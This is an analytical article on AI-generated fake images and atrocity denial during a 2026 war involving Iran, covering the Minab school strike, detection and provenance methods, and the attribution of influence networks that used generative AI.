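### Fake pictures of a real bombing

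On the day of the strike, Iran's embassy in Austria posted a picture on X of a child's bloodstained backpack and linked it to the school. Tuquero (2026) reported for PolitiFact that the picture was AI-generated. But rescuers did find real small backpacks in the rubble, along with drawings, coloured pencils and worksheets, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).

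Another image supposedly showed parents burying their children, whose wrapped bodies lay in front of them. Framed photographs on two of the bodies showed the same girl, and people in the background merged together. Atkinson traced the image to an X user who admitted it was AI-generated and said he had shared it "symbolically to reflect the scale of the tragedy". Others reposted it without his admission. Zarah Sultana, a British member of parliament, shared what seems to be the same image.

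Some false material worked against the victims of the Minab school strike. The day before the strike, a fake picture with a Gemini watermark showed military equipment at a school in Isfahan, according to a summary of an article in The Atlantic. It may have made some viewers more likely to see the Minab school as a military target. After the strike, X users shared screenshots from a Telegram channel called Radio Gilan as proof that the IRGC had admitted hitting the school by accident. The channel was not official, and Iran had made no such admission.

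Mahsa Alimardani, who studies technology threats at the human rights group WITNESS, told Tuquero that Iran had "illustrated real deaths with fabricated imagery". She said that identifying those fakes gave ammunition to people who denied the bombing. The embassy's fake picture is evidence only about the embassy's honesty. It is a good reason to check the next Iranian picture, but a very poor reason to conclude, as deniers might, that other pictures, or even the whole attack, were fake too.

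It is hard to tell how much the exposed fakes added to the denial. In the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes*, Alimardani describes opposition media and accounts in the Iranian diaspora that dismissed verified pictures of casualties with remarks like "the lighting is too good". People who judged the pictures by how they looked, as some did with the photograph of the graves, may never have seen the backpack. Many also had older reasons to distrust anything the Iranian government published.

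When fact-checkers debunk a fake, they can limit the damage by also reporting what is known about the event behind it. Below its verdict on the funeral image, Full Fact wrote that a strike had reportedly happened and that satellite images showed several strikes and burn marks around a school in Minab.

### What happened at the school, and who did it

The evidence for the strike is independent of the fake pictures. EBU Spotlight reports that journalists in the Eurovision network located the school by combining satellite images, witness videos and Persian signs on two nearby Revolutionary Guard buildings. The Associated Press analysed satellite images and found that munitions had hit at least five buildings in the compound. The school had once been part of the neighbouring Guard base, but a fence had separated them for more than a decade.

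Forensic Architecture, a research group that reconstructs attacks from images and 3D models, used older satellite pictures to show that the building was a school. Its researcher Samaneh Moafi explained the findings in Democracy Now!'s *Trump Says Images of Bombed Iran School Could Be “AI”*. By October 2015, the watchtower and other military features were gone and the school had new entrances and walls. It had a football pitch by 2017, and by 2018 its walls were blue and pink, for the boys' and girls' sections.

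The list of the dead is harder to fake than a photograph. Airwars (2026) has identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Its researchers matched siblings, parents and teachers across dozens of sources. Many of these sources were interviews in Iranian media, which the state controls, but other evidence came from people with no wish to help the government. The Balochistan Human Rights Documentation Network, which says Iran's Baluch minority often faces repression, spoke with two of the bereaved families. A Minab resident told the Associated Press that the authorities had made parents attend a state funeral.

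Early death tolls now look somewhat high. On 9 April Anadolu, Turkey's state news agency, reported that the Minab prosecutor had lowered the official figure from 168 to 156. A government that had invented a massacre would have had little reason to lower the toll. Iran's football team still wore pins reading "#168" when it arrived at the World Cup that summer.

The evidence for who was responsible is less direct. The New York Times (2026) found that a precision strike had severely damaged the school at about the same time as attacks on the adjoining naval base. It also verified a video, published by Iran's semi-official Mehr news agency, of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting that base on 28 February. The United States uses Tomahawks. Trump claimed that Iran has them too, but PolitiFact's *Trump says Iran has Tomahawks* calls this unproven. The video does not show a missile hitting the school,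 so it is evidence of American responsibility only when combined with the place and timing of the other strikes.

The strongest evidence came from the American side. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cites two US officials who said the military's preliminary finding was that the US was responsible. Another official told the Associated Press that the military had known from the start that it had carried out strikes in the area. An analyst had identified the building as a school up to seven years earlier, but the people choosing targets did not know. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concludes that the military's use of outdated intelligence showed it had failed to take all feasible precautions.

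There is little doubt that the strike happened or that American forces were responsible, but some questions remain open. No independent investigators reached the site during the fighting to examine missile fragments, and accounts differ on whether two or three missiles hit the school. The Pentagon has not published its report. According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress said that a general had submitted a first version in April and that Central Command had held on to it. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter openly hostile to Trump, says that in September Bloomberg, citing officials involved in the review, blamed old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI in targeting.

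### "Those images that you have"

Trump changed his account of the Minab strike several times. In March he blamed Iran. On 24 June he said it might never be known who was at fault (Pamuk and Singh, 2026, *Trump says it may never be known who was at fault*). By mid-July he had suggested that the evidence was generated by AI (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Shrugs Off Minab Strike That Killed Over 100 Children*).

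In a Fox News interview, Trey Yingst told Trump that images from the site showed what appeared to be Tomahawk fragments, and asked whether old intelligence or a mistake could have led to the strike. Trump agreed that it was possible, then added that "it's also possible that those images that you have are AI-generated". He did not identify a particular image or give a reason to think it was fake.

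Some doubt about the fragments was reasonable, because Iran controlled the site and one of its embassies had already posted a fake. Even if every picture of a fragment were fake, the satellite images, the names of the dead and the findings of the American investigation would still be evidence. Military investigators could also consult their own strike records, which did not depend on Iranian images.

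This is a simple case of the liar's dividend. Trump only had to mention that the pictures could be fake, which his audience already knew was possible. He did not have to show or even say that they were. It is unclear whether the remark changed anyone's mind, since people who trusted him had been hearing since March that Iran was to blame.

### How the accusation spreads

*Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argues that denying an atrocity used to require control over the evidence. During the 2020–2022 war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, the government cut communications, which probably helped to hide what was happening. Now anyone with a social media account can cast doubt on a real picture by calling it fake or by circulating a fake of the same event. The lie can work even if fact-checkers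 later disprove it, as long as people have already formed an opinion by then.

In one case, Saeed Ismail, a young man displaced from northern Gaza, was raising money online to feed his family. Accounts on the social network Bluesky accused him of being an AI creation because the writing embroidered on his blanket was garbled, and he spent hours arguing that he was real. Lists of AI clues usually include illegible writing, but misspelled English is also common on mass-produced textiles.

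In April 2024, unknown people used AI to add a third leg to a photograph of an injured man at Gaza's Al Shifa Hospital. The obvious error made the picture useful to others, who shared it as proof that images of Palestinian victims were fake. The open-source investigator Tal Hagin found the original photograph, but the altered one kept circulating.

In a third case, critics had good reason to distrust a video's message but wrongly called the video AI-generated. The May 2025 video showed Palestinians queuing and cheering at an aid site run by the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, which the United States and Israel backed. Hany Farid found no sign of AI generation, and Alimardani and Rigot consider the video propaganda made from real footage. A better objection would have been that one clip of a cheering crowd is weak evidence of how Palestinians in general saw the foundation, at whose sites people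 had been killed.

Fakes can also make it easier to dismiss real footage from opponents of the Iranian government. In January 2026 Iran violently put down protests, and guards at checkpoints searched phones and detained people who had footage of the protests. In April the pro-Israel commentator Eyal Yakoby posted an AI-generated image of blood-soaked Tehran streets as a picture of the killings during that crackdown. Fact-checkers exposed the image, which gave the Iranian government an example it could use to cast doubt on genuine records, though Alimardani and Rigot do not cite an official who did so.

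Disbelieving true information can also be physically dangerous. During the June 2025 war, some Iranians reportedly thought their government was inventing or exaggerating civilian deaths until they saw the damage themselves. Others distrusted Israel's evacuation warnings, which were often vague and circulated alongside AI-generated emergency alerts and forged official messages. Someone who ignored every alert to avoid being fooled by forgeries might have stayed in a building that was about to be bombed.

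How much of this is due to AI is disputed. *Gaza and the rise of synthetic militarism* (Kuntsman and Stein, 2026) places accusations of AI fakery against victims in a much longer colonial history. Ron Schleifer, who teaches psychological warfare at Ariel University, said of propaganda in general that AI "didn't change anything; it just shortened processes". Making the third leg at Al Shifa required some kind of image editor. The accusations against Ismail and the Minab pictures relied only on the public knowing what AI could do, and the claim that the bombed school was in Kabul did not rely on that knowledge.

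### A prime minister with five fingers

In the second week of the war, social media users claimed that a real video of a televised address by Benjamin Netanyahu was AI-generated, and rumours spread that he was dead or wounded. Netanyahu replied with a video of himself ordering coffee in a Jerusalem café to show that he was alive and had five fingers on his hand, according to *Iran War and AI Fuel Fake Images* (Benson and Novoselsky, 2026). Around the same time, an Israeli government plane flew to Berlin, and posts in Europe claimed that he had fled there, though there was no evidence that he was on board.

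Counting fingers is a familiar test for AI images, but in a single frame of real video, motion blur or compression can make a ring, a sleeve or the edge of a palm look like an extra finger. Viewers can check by watching the hand in the frames before and after, in the best available copy of the broadcast.

Grok called genuine videos of Netanyahu deepfakes, so anyone who asked it to check them could come away more suspicious. The café video was also weak evidence by itself that he was alive, because someone who believed that his office had faked one video to hide his death would expect it to fake another.

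The contents of the video are more useful. A checker can compare the café's counter, menu and street view with photographs that customers posted before the war, look for other recordings of the visit, and ask the staff and customers who were there. An address from an office gives a checker much less to examine, because one team controls the camera and the room. An appearance before reporters from competing outlets, each with their own camera, would be stronger evidence than either, especially if he answered a question about that day's news.

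An odd-looking hand is far too little evidence that the Israeli prime minister's office was concealing his death. That would have required ministers, doctors, guards and relatives to stay silent in a country whose internet was still working. Israel's military censorship made secrecy seem more plausible, but hiding a leader's death would go far beyond its rules on missile damage and air defences.

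### How a detector can discredit a real picture

A correct detector result can still mislead people. Someone who posted only the watermark result for the sharpened photograph of the pilot in Kuwait would be right about the file but could convince others that the scene never happened. Alimardani and Rigot want platforms to show how a picture was edited, so that people stop treating any use of AI as proof that the picture is fake.

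False alarms create a different problem, because people can go looking for them. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of real pictures, the illustrative rate used earlier for videos, and its mistakes are independent of each other. If someone tests n real pictures of the same event, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If a detector wrongly flags 5% of genuine photographs and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 23% for five pictures and 64% for twenty. Someone who wants to deny an attack can test twenty genuine photographs and post only one that is flagged as fake. Running one genuine picture through many detectors also raises the chance of a false flag, but more slowly, because detectors tend to make similar mistakes. Before accepting a screenshot of a score, it helps to ask how many pictures and tools the person tried, and whether they used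 the original or a copy that several apps had compressed.

Specialists can run better tests, but these take time. After the June 2025 war, *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World* (Alimardani and Gregory, 2025) warned of a growing gap between the sophistication of AI deception and analysts' ability to detect it. In spring 2026, Alimardani's team received more requests for forensic examinations than ever before. Sam Dubberley, who leads digital investigations at Human Rights Watch, said that his team still established what happened in the same way, but that fakes had slowed the work. Investigators preserving images for a possible trial now have to show that each one is not synthetic, as well as where and when it was taken.

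### Did people stop trusting real pictures?

Many people who work with war images believe trust has fallen. Jacki Alexander, who runs the Jerusalem media watchdog HonestReporting, told Benson and Novoselsky that people "believe nothing and everything". Alimardani told the Reuters Institute that the speed of lies had created "a lack of trust for everyone".

Alimardani and Alexander see a great deal of material, and theirs are informed impressions. But Alimardani hears mostly from people who already have a doubtful picture, and Alexander's job is to look for misleading coverage. Neither gave figures for trust before and after the war began, or tried to separate the effect of AI fakes from that of censorship and official lies. The distrust among Iranians in June 2025 had built up over decades, according to Alimardani and Rigot, so AI can explain at most part of it.

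To measure the effect of fakes, researchers could show a random half of a group pictures already exposed as fake and the other half unrelated pictures, then ask everyone which pictures in a new set are real. If 60% of people normally believe a real photograph and seeing fakes lowers that to 55%, the experiment would need about 1,500 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level.

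The researchers would also have to include fake pictures in the final set. Suppose people at first believe 80% of the real pictures and 40% of the fakes, and after a warning they believe 60% and 20%. They have become more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart, because the gap is still 40 points. A survey about only whether people trust what they see online would measure the fall in trust, but not their ability to tell real pictures from fakes. A fall in trust could be an improvement if belief in fakes fell much further than belief in real pictures.

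Even a well-designed experiment of this kind would measure reactions over only a few minutes, so it could not show whether people who doubted the Minab pictures in March accepted them after the American military's preliminary finding became public.

### Showing that a picture is real

Investigators can expose a fake from a single impossible detail, but to show that a picture is real they need several pieces of evidence that would have been hard to fake together.

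People checking a picture start by asking whoever took it for the original file. A photograph straight from a phone is sharper than a copy from X, and it usually records the time and the device, and sometimes the location. Anyone can change that information, so the pictures taken just before and after are often more convincing. A person who really filmed a burning building will often have a blurred first attempt, a second angle and perhaps an unrelated photograph from ten minutes earlier.

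The next step is to find recordings by other people and check that the details agree. The same wall should fall at the same moment in two clips, and smoke should drift in directions that fit the two viewpoints. In Minab, satellite images provided this check, and it helped that some came from companies and governments with no reason to support Iran's account.

Geolocation is more persuasive when investigators have pictures from before the attack. Forensic Architecture collected photographs and videos of ceremonies and book fairs from the school's website, some of them only weeks old. The group used them to build a 3D model of the building that included the classroom decorations and the bright paint on the stairs. Investigators can compare pictures of the ruins with such a model, and a faker would have had to get the same details right from every angle.

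Provenance records could make some of this work faster. Under C2PA, a standard for recording where a file came from, a camera calculates a short code from the image data and signs it with a secret key. Software can later check the signature and recalculate the code, which will no longer match if someone has changed even one pixel without recording the edit. The signature does not prove the scene was genuine, because a camera will also sign a photograph of a screen. A missing signature means almost nothing, since most phones do not sign pictures and most platforms do not show the records. Alimardani said that for this reason provenance was not yet a factor in the Iran war.

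A complete record can also endanger a witness in Iran. In January, people in Shiraz sent WITNESS photographs that showed only blood on the pavement, because raising the phone higher might have attracted attention. Such pictures have no skyline or street sign that could be used to geolocate them. The time and location stored in the file could help confirm a picture, but could also identify the photographer to guards at a checkpoint. Alimardani and Rigot recommend apps such as Tella and Proofmode, which let witnesses encrypt what they record and choose which identifying details to attach.

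## Which fakes came from governments

Checks that expose a fake picture seldom show who made it. This matters because people have good reason to doubt a government's other pictures if it published a forged picture of an attack, but not if the forgery came from a stranger who merely supports that government.

### Degrees of proof

Evidence that a government was involved varies greatly in strength. The table runs from the strongest kind to the weakest.

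| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An official account posted the fake | The government published it | Who made it, and whether the staff knew it was fake |
| A platform or laboratory traced the operators | Where they work, and sometimes for whom | Who gave the orders, if the trace ends at a country |
| The accounts behave like a known state operation | A reason to investigate them | Whether they are state accounts, imitators or sincere supporters |
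| The content favours one side | Almost nothing | Who made it |

Identifying who runs an account usually takes information that only the platform has, such as the devices and connections behind it. Outsiders can rarely check the platform's attribution, so the exact wording matters. Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) attributes one network to the media wing of Pakistan's military, but links an Iranian network only to "individuals in Iran". Meta evidently names a government body when it thinks the evidence is good enough, so its wording doesn't support attributing the Iranian network to the government.

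An account's behaviour is weaker evidence that a government is behind it. In *Potential State-Backed Influence Campaigns Under Scrutiny in Iran Case*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, examined two posts supporting Iran's security forces. It noticed that both accounts had usernames containing a code associated with a pro-Iranian hacking group, and that both were less than two months old when they posted. The board said these signs suggested a possible influence operation. But any supporter can put the same code in a username, and ordinary users also post from new accounts.

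### What Iranian officials and state media posted

Iran's embassy in Austria posted the AI-generated picture of a child's backpack, and the Tehran Times posted the fake satellite image of an American radar. The embassy represents the Iranian government directly. The newspaper is less directly connected to the government, although Tuquero describes it as state-controlled.

It is harder to tell whether the staff knew the pictures were fake. Someone at the embassy may have found the backpack pictures online and believed they were real. An earlier copy from an unrelated account or a prompt correction by the embassy would support that explanation. The embassy would be responsible for the post either way, but carelessly reposting fakes is very different from making them.

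Iranian state media had also shared an AI-generated picture of a downed F-35 fighter during the June 2025 war. Three such cases in two wars make it less likely that all of them were innocent mistakes, though some may have been, because state media and embassies post a great deal.

Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS told Tuquero that the Iranian government's story of the war depends on the nation looking "oppressed yet militarily victorious". The pictures of the backpack and the ruined radar fit those two themes. Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank hostile to Iran's government, thought that pictures like the one of the F-35 were meant to raise public confidence in Iran's defences. Both explanations give the government a motive, but an unpaid supporter would probably choose the same subjects, so they don't establish who made the pictures.

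Some of the official material was AI-generated but not fake in this sense. *How Iran-linked social media accounts faked Irish and Scottish profiles* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that Europol, the EU's police agency, acted between February and April against thousands of accounts affiliated with the Revolutionary Guards, including the Guards' main X account, which had more than 150,000 followers. Europol said the posts used AI-generated videos to glorify the Guards and called on people to avenge Khamenei. A video can glorify the Guards without pretending to record a real event. The EU had listed the Guards as a terrorist organisation on 19 February, which gave police a legal basis to act whether or not a post was fake.

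### Lucy, Fiona and the women from Texas

The best-documented covert network of the war's first weeks became public on 11 March. In *From Texas to Tehran*, Murray and Linvill (2026) of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub tied at least 62 accounts to the Revolutionary Guards. The Jerusalem Post reported 61 accounts: 47 on X, nine on Instagram and five on Bluesky.

Most of the accounts posed as women. Some had names like Lucy or Fiona and supported Scottish independence. Others claimed to be Irish, in some cases recent converts to Islam. Still others claimed to be Latina activists in Texas, California, Venezuela and Chile. Their profile pictures were mostly stolen or AI-generated. Real Scottish and Irish people talked to the accounts. *Irish unity, Palestine and Soleimani*, from the extremism and disinformation research group ISD, covers four of the accounts in the period before the war.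 These four posed as users in Northern Ireland and mixed posts about Irish reunification and Palestine with messages that suited Iran.

Within 24 hours of the first strikes, accounts in the network began posting Iranian war propaganda. They praised Khamenei as a martyr, shared footage of Iranian attacks and posted at least one AI-generated image of a wrecked American base. This is the clearest known case of a covert network with traced links to Iran spreading an AI-generated fake of the war.

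There is good evidence that the operators were in Iran. X's data showed that five accounts connected through its "Iran Android App" and ten through its "West Asia Android App". According to Instagram's data, eight of the nine Instagram accounts were in Iran. The 13 Latina accounts had almost identical posting times. One supposedly British account copied another account's post and left a Persian character at the start of a hashtag, which suggests that someone had been switching keyboards.

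Some of these clues would be weak on their own. Many Iranians abroad have a Persian keyboard, and anyone interested in politics might have started posting about the war on 28 February. But it is very hard to explain why supposed Texans, Chileans and Scots would all turn openly pro-Iranian at the same time unless somebody was coordinating them.

Iran's internet blackout is another reason to suspect official help. On 10 March a government spokesperson said that internet access would go to "those who can carry our voice further", so anyone who kept posting propaganda from inside Iran that month probably had the government's permission. But the app label does not prove where an operator was on a particular day, and neither the label nor the blackout shows whether the operators worked for the Guards, another Iranian agency or a contractor. Both are stronger evidence that people in Iran ran the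 network than that the Guards did.

AI played a fairly small part in the operation. The researchers saw no sign that a language model had written the posts, and some contained human mistakes. The X accounts published 59,403 original posts, which had relatively limited reach. X has since suspended most of the accounts.

### The 294 accounts that Meta removed

On the day Clemson published its findings, Meta announced that it had removed a network of 294 Instagram accounts, eight Facebook accounts and two pages that people in Iran had been running. Meta had removed the network in the last quarter of 2025, so those accounts could not have posted fakes of the war, which began on 28 February.

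The network had two layers. "Creator" accounts posed as people such as an American political scientist and an Albanian cartoonist, each with a detailed life story and several AI-generated photographs. They reposted content from real pro-Palestinian accounts and tagged those accounts, probably hoping to be reposted in return. Simpler "amplifier" accounts then liked and commented on the posts. About 41,000 accounts followed the Instagram personas, but real users hardly engaged with them. After the removal, the operators came back with cruder accounts. Some commented on protests inside Iran, while others posed as Americans and stayed mostly inactive.

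Meta also said in March, on the twelfth day of the war, that it had not yet seen significant new campaigns connected with the conflict. David Agranovich, who leads the company's work against such threats, said that influence operations "don't usually appear overnight", according to The Record's *Iranian influence operation using fake personas to deceive US Instagram users disrupted* (2026). Clemson's findings are consistent with Meta's statement, because that network was an old one with a new subject and had only nine known accounts on Instagram. But they show a weakness in Agranovich's reasoning, since operators who already have accounts and followers can change the subject in a day.

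Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes three further networks from Iran that Meta had found by August, aimed mainly at African countries, Azerbaijan and the United States. The network aimed at the United States had four Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts. Its operators posed as activists, students and graphic designers, and tagged real journalists and politicians in their posts. The Instagram accounts had about 79,400 followers. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) mentions anti-Republican memes.

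All three networks used generative AI, but Meta's descriptions of them do not mention fake footage of the war. This is only weak evidence that they posted none, because Meta removes such networks for hiding who runs them, whatever they post, and summarizes each network's content in a few sentences.

### Seven journalists who did not exist

In October OpenAI exposed an operation that had deceived editors instead of followers. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls it "Bogus Bylines". People in Iran used ChatGPT through a VPN to polish articles and accompanying pitches, then submitted them under the names of seven invented Western journalists. According to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI*, the company found nearly 100 articles, mostly about the war, published between July 2025 and October 2026. Radio Farda, a Persian-language broadcaster funded by the US government, puts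 the number of outlets at 12.

The operators placed more articles after the war began, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). They also generated social media comments that blamed the United States for aggression, called Israel an unreliable ally and portrayed Iran as a victim defending itself, according to *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026) by the Israeli broadcaster i24NEWS.

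OpenAI rated the campaign's impact at four on a scale of six because it had placed material in established outlets. One of them had nearly two million Facebook followers, though that figure does not measure how many people read the planted articles. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that, in the Russian and Iranian operations OpenAI examined, planting stories in established outlets seemed to reach more people than running fake accounts.

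The Jerusalem Post found one of the articles, headlined "The Knesset Revolt Netanyahu Couldn't Prevent" and credited to "Noah Lamington". An invented byline is a serious deception because it misleads readers about who wrote the article and why, even if every fact in it is correct. But the byline is not evidence that the same people, or anyone else in Iran's government, made fake videos of the war.

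OpenAI traced the ChatGPT accounts to Iran. The Jerusalem Post ran the headline "Iran made fake journalists", but it isn't certain that the operators worked for the government. They probably had a state client, since few private citizens would spend more than a year placing foreign policy articles around the world under invented names. They also used ChatGPT to write internal reports on their results, so they probably reported to someone. OpenAI found that they exaggerated their success, so their own figures are a poor guide to how many people they influenced.

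Editors could have caught some of the invented journalists. Several had social media accounts, and further investigation placed the operators in Iran or elsewhere in West Asia. An editor who receives a pitch from an unknown American writer can check the location X shows for the account, call an editor who has published the writer, and ask for notes or recordings from an interview in the article.

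### How SalamPix pictures reached German newsrooms

Fake pictures also entered the news through photo agencies, which editors normally trust. In early March the Dutch news agency ANP removed about 1,000 photographs related to Iran from its database because it suspected that some had been manipulated with AI. *How fake images from Iran misled media outlets* (Baig and Kietzmann, 2026) traces the pictures to an Iranian agency called SalamPix, which supplied them to Abaca Press, an established French agency. Abaca passed them to the German picture services dpa Picture Alliance, ddp and Imago, and Der Spiegel took them from those services.

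The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI end up in major German media* lists Die Zeit, Süddeutsche Zeitung, Stern, Welt and several broadcasters among the outlets affected besides Der Spiegel. Deutsche Welle (DW), which published Baig and Kietzmann's account, found SalamPix pictures in its own coverage and removed them all.

At Der Spiegel's request, the German forensics company Neuramancer examined five suspicious pictures and judged three likely to be AI-generated. The Decoder identifies two of the three as an aerial view of an Iranian aircraft carrier and a portrait of Ali Khamenei with his son. DW's checkers examined a street scene that supposedly showed the aftermath of a missile strike in Tehran. An editor who zoomed in could have noticed that the writing on a wall and a car was not Persian, Arabic or any other language, and that the walls of a building bulged.

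Few editors had time to zoom in on the pictures they received. DW gets an average of 140,000 a day from agencies, and a German legal principle called the "agency privilege" generally lets news outlets rely on what agencies send them. Kaptur's *A question of trust*, from a publication about the photography business, describes the arrangement as a chain in which each company vouches for the one before it. Such a chain can give much less protection than its length suggests if companies rely on earlier checks instead of doing their own. Suppose Abaca, a German agency and a newspaper would each miss one fake in ten. If all three check every picture independently, one fake in 1,000 reaches readers, but if only Abaca checks and the other two trust it, one in ten does.

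The evidence that a government was behind the pictures is much weaker than the evidence that some were fake. The Decoder's headline calls them Iranian propaganda, and an impressive aerial view of an Iranian warship would suit the Revolutionary Guards. If SalamPix took that picture from a platform that the Guards run, German newspapers printed official propaganda credited to a French agency. But that would not show that the Guards supplied the other pictures, or that SalamPix knew it was selling propaganda.

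Other SalamPix pictures hardly served the government's interests. One AI-generated image had a caption about security forces opening fire on protesters in Tehran on 8 January. A suspicious picture from 2022 showed demonstrators clashing with security forces in the Kurdish city of Mahabad. An agency that wanted pictures to sell whenever Iran was in the news would have had a motive to fake them whether or not they helped the government. Baig and Kietzmann do not establish who made the images or why, so commercial fraud is at least as plausible as a state operation.

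### Lego films and a paying customer

The most famous AI-generated Iranian material of the war was open propaganda that deceived hardly anyone about what had happened. It came from Explosive Media, a group in Iran that started in 2025 and makes animated films in the style of Lego movies. In one, plastic versions of Trump and Netanyahu sit beside Satan. Trump holds a binder marked "Epstein Files" and then fires a rocket at Iran, and the film goes on to show the aftermath of the strike on a girls' school. Another shows Trump sweating, with an AI-generated rap as the soundtrack. No viewer would mistake a toy president for a recording of the real one, so these films are not fakes in the same sense as the fake of the Burj Khalifa burning.

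Viewers could still be misled about who was paying for Explosive Media's films. A representative described the group as a "student-led media team" with no connection to the government, but in April a representative told the BBC that the government was a "customer" and that officials had directly commissioned several projects. The admission is good evidence of a business relationship, because the group had good reason to play it down. It does not show that the government ordered every film, or which ones it paid for.

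Reposts by state media are weaker evidence that a government made a fake. The research company Graphika traced an early film to Explosive Media's Telegram channel. The Tasnim news agency, which has ties to the Revolutionary Guards, reposted it within an hour, but so did the Russian state broadcaster RT. Tasnim may have known the film was coming, or its staff may just follow the channel. The style doesn't identify the maker either, because other Iranian accounts and Nukta, a media outlet in Pakistan, copied it.

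If the government commissioned a film and the group presented it as the work of independent students, the film was part of an influence operation, even though nothing in it pretended to be real. A line saying who paid for it would have removed the deception without spoiling the joke.

### American and Israeli material

The White House also published AI-made and film-style videos about the war. Marc Owen Jones, a professor at Northwestern University in Qatar, compared the two countries' propaganda and thought the Lego films told a real story, while the American videos relied mostly on clips from Hollywood films. A montage of film scenes is propaganda but not a fake by the standard that applies to Explosive Media, as long as viewers can tell what they are looking at. The American videos also have a clearer source than the Lego films, since the White House posts under its own name.

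Montages that cut between a film and real footage of a strike carry a risk that Lego films do not, because viewers may not know which explosion really happened. Anyone can also copy three seconds of a montage and repost them as news. A checker who finds such a clip should look for the full official video before deciding who deceived whom. Whoever cut out the explosion and gave it a false caption made the fake, but an official editor who mixed film and real footage without labels made the fake much easier to produce.

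Netanyahu addressed Iranians in Farsi using an AI-generated voice. The message was his own, unlike a forgery that attributes invented statements to an opponent, but an unlabelled synthetic voice could still make listeners believe that he had spoken Farsi himself. It could also help later forgers, because people who have heard one official recording in an artificial voice can't treat such a voice as a sign that the next recording is fake. They would have to check whether his office had published it.

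Researchers have also found covert campaigns that favoured the American and Israeli side. Citizen Lab's *We Say You Want a Revolution* (2025) describes one that used AI during the June 2025 war to urge Iranians to overthrow their government. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that the network had closely synchronised its posts with Israel's air strikes on Evin Prison in Tehran. It judged that the most likely operator was an Israeli government agency or a contractor under close government supervision. Timing is stronger evidence here than it was for the Clemson accounts, because anyone can start posting about a war once it is in the news, but it is hard to match posts to a particular air strike without knowing that it is coming.

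Meta's August report covers an Israeli network from the 2026 war period. The network had 1,044 Instagram accounts, 215 Facebook accounts and four pages, and about 248,000 accounts followed the Instagram accounts. The operators spread anti-government messages in Iran, but also anti-immigrant messages in France, Britain and Australia and partisan content in Togo and Gabon. Automated accounts used AI to write comments that made the main accounts look popular. Meta thinks a commercial company probably ran the network for several clients, but does not name the clients.

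Someone paid for the Iranian part of that work. The Israeli government is an obvious suspect, but exiled opponents of the Islamic Republic or a private donor could also have funded it. Calling it an Israeli state campaign would repeat the mistake of attributing every network in Iran to the Iranian state.

Neither of Meta's 2026 reports lists a covert network from the United States. The reports cover only what Meta found on its own platforms, so they offer little evidence of what American agencies were doing elsewhere. Which networks get exposed depends on where investigators look as well as who is active. Somewhat reassuringly, Darren Linvill of Clemson, who helped expose the Lucy and Fiona accounts, also first detected the campaign around Evin Prison and passed it to Citizen Lab.

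Official investigators have been doing less of this work. During Trump's second term, the administration closed the FBI's task force on foreign influence and a State Department office that countered foreign disinformation. Emerson Brooking, strategy director of the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told Tuquero that Americans had "effectively made ourselves blind to this threat". Without those offices, the public depends more on companies, which don't have to publish the technical evidence they see, and on universities, which can publish their findings but have access to much less of that evidence.

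### Bias or a planned weapon

Brooking says that Iran spreads its propaganda through false news sites, inauthentic accounts and media outlets that pose as independent. He disagrees with the common view that Iran mass-produces fakes. "The content is biased and covertly placed, but it is rarely wholly invented," he told Tuquero. He does not consider it harmless, and calls secret propaganda a core instrument of Iran's national security policy.

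The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues in *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars* that Iran was losing on the battlefield and compensating with "an aggressive, multiplatform disinformation campaign" that included AI-generated pictures of successful strikes. Trump went further and called AI Iran's "disinformation weapon".

CSIS based its analysis on 19 Bluesky accounts. Its researchers picked accounts whose habits resembled those of earlier Iranian operations, such as posting in rapid bursts, getting little response from ordinary users and linking to Iranian websites that the US Justice Department had flagged. They then sorted 9,012 posts from the accounts' feeds by theme. The researchers say they have not proved a link between the accounts and the Iranian state, but they treat the posts as a guide to Iran's strategy.

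This reasoning is partly circular. Researchers who choose accounts because they post what Iran would want will find that those accounts post what Iran would want. The large number of ordinary people posting against the war makes the problem worse. As an invented example, suppose 100,000 accounts are posting against the war and Iran runs 100 of them. A behavioural test that catches 90% of Iran's accounts and wrongly flags only 1% of the others will flag 90 Iranian accounts and 999 ordinary ones, so only about 8% of the flagged accounts would be Iran's. The real number of ordinary opponents was certainly large, since CSIS cites a poll in which 61% of Americans disapproved of the war.

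Posts from the 19 accounts that played on divisions inside Western countries got about 41% more reposts than the comparison group. Much of that material was opinion about petrol prices, Trump's motives and the cost of the war, which needs no fake pictures. Posts about Iran's strength and suffering, a group that included fabricated military successes, got about 35% fewer reposts than the comparison group. Even if all 19 accounts were Iranian, these results don't suggest that invented victories were Iran's most effective propaganda.

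The better-traced cases mostly support Brooking. The nearly 100 planted articles carried false names, and the networks that Meta removed relied on false identities. Brooking spoke to Tuquero on 19 March, months before OpenAI and Meta published most of those findings. The pictures of the backpack, the radar and the F-35, and the Clemson network's picture of a wrecked base, are evidence against Brooking's view. They show that official Iranian outlets and a covert network in Iran published invented pictures more than once, but they are not enough to show a plan to flood the world with them.

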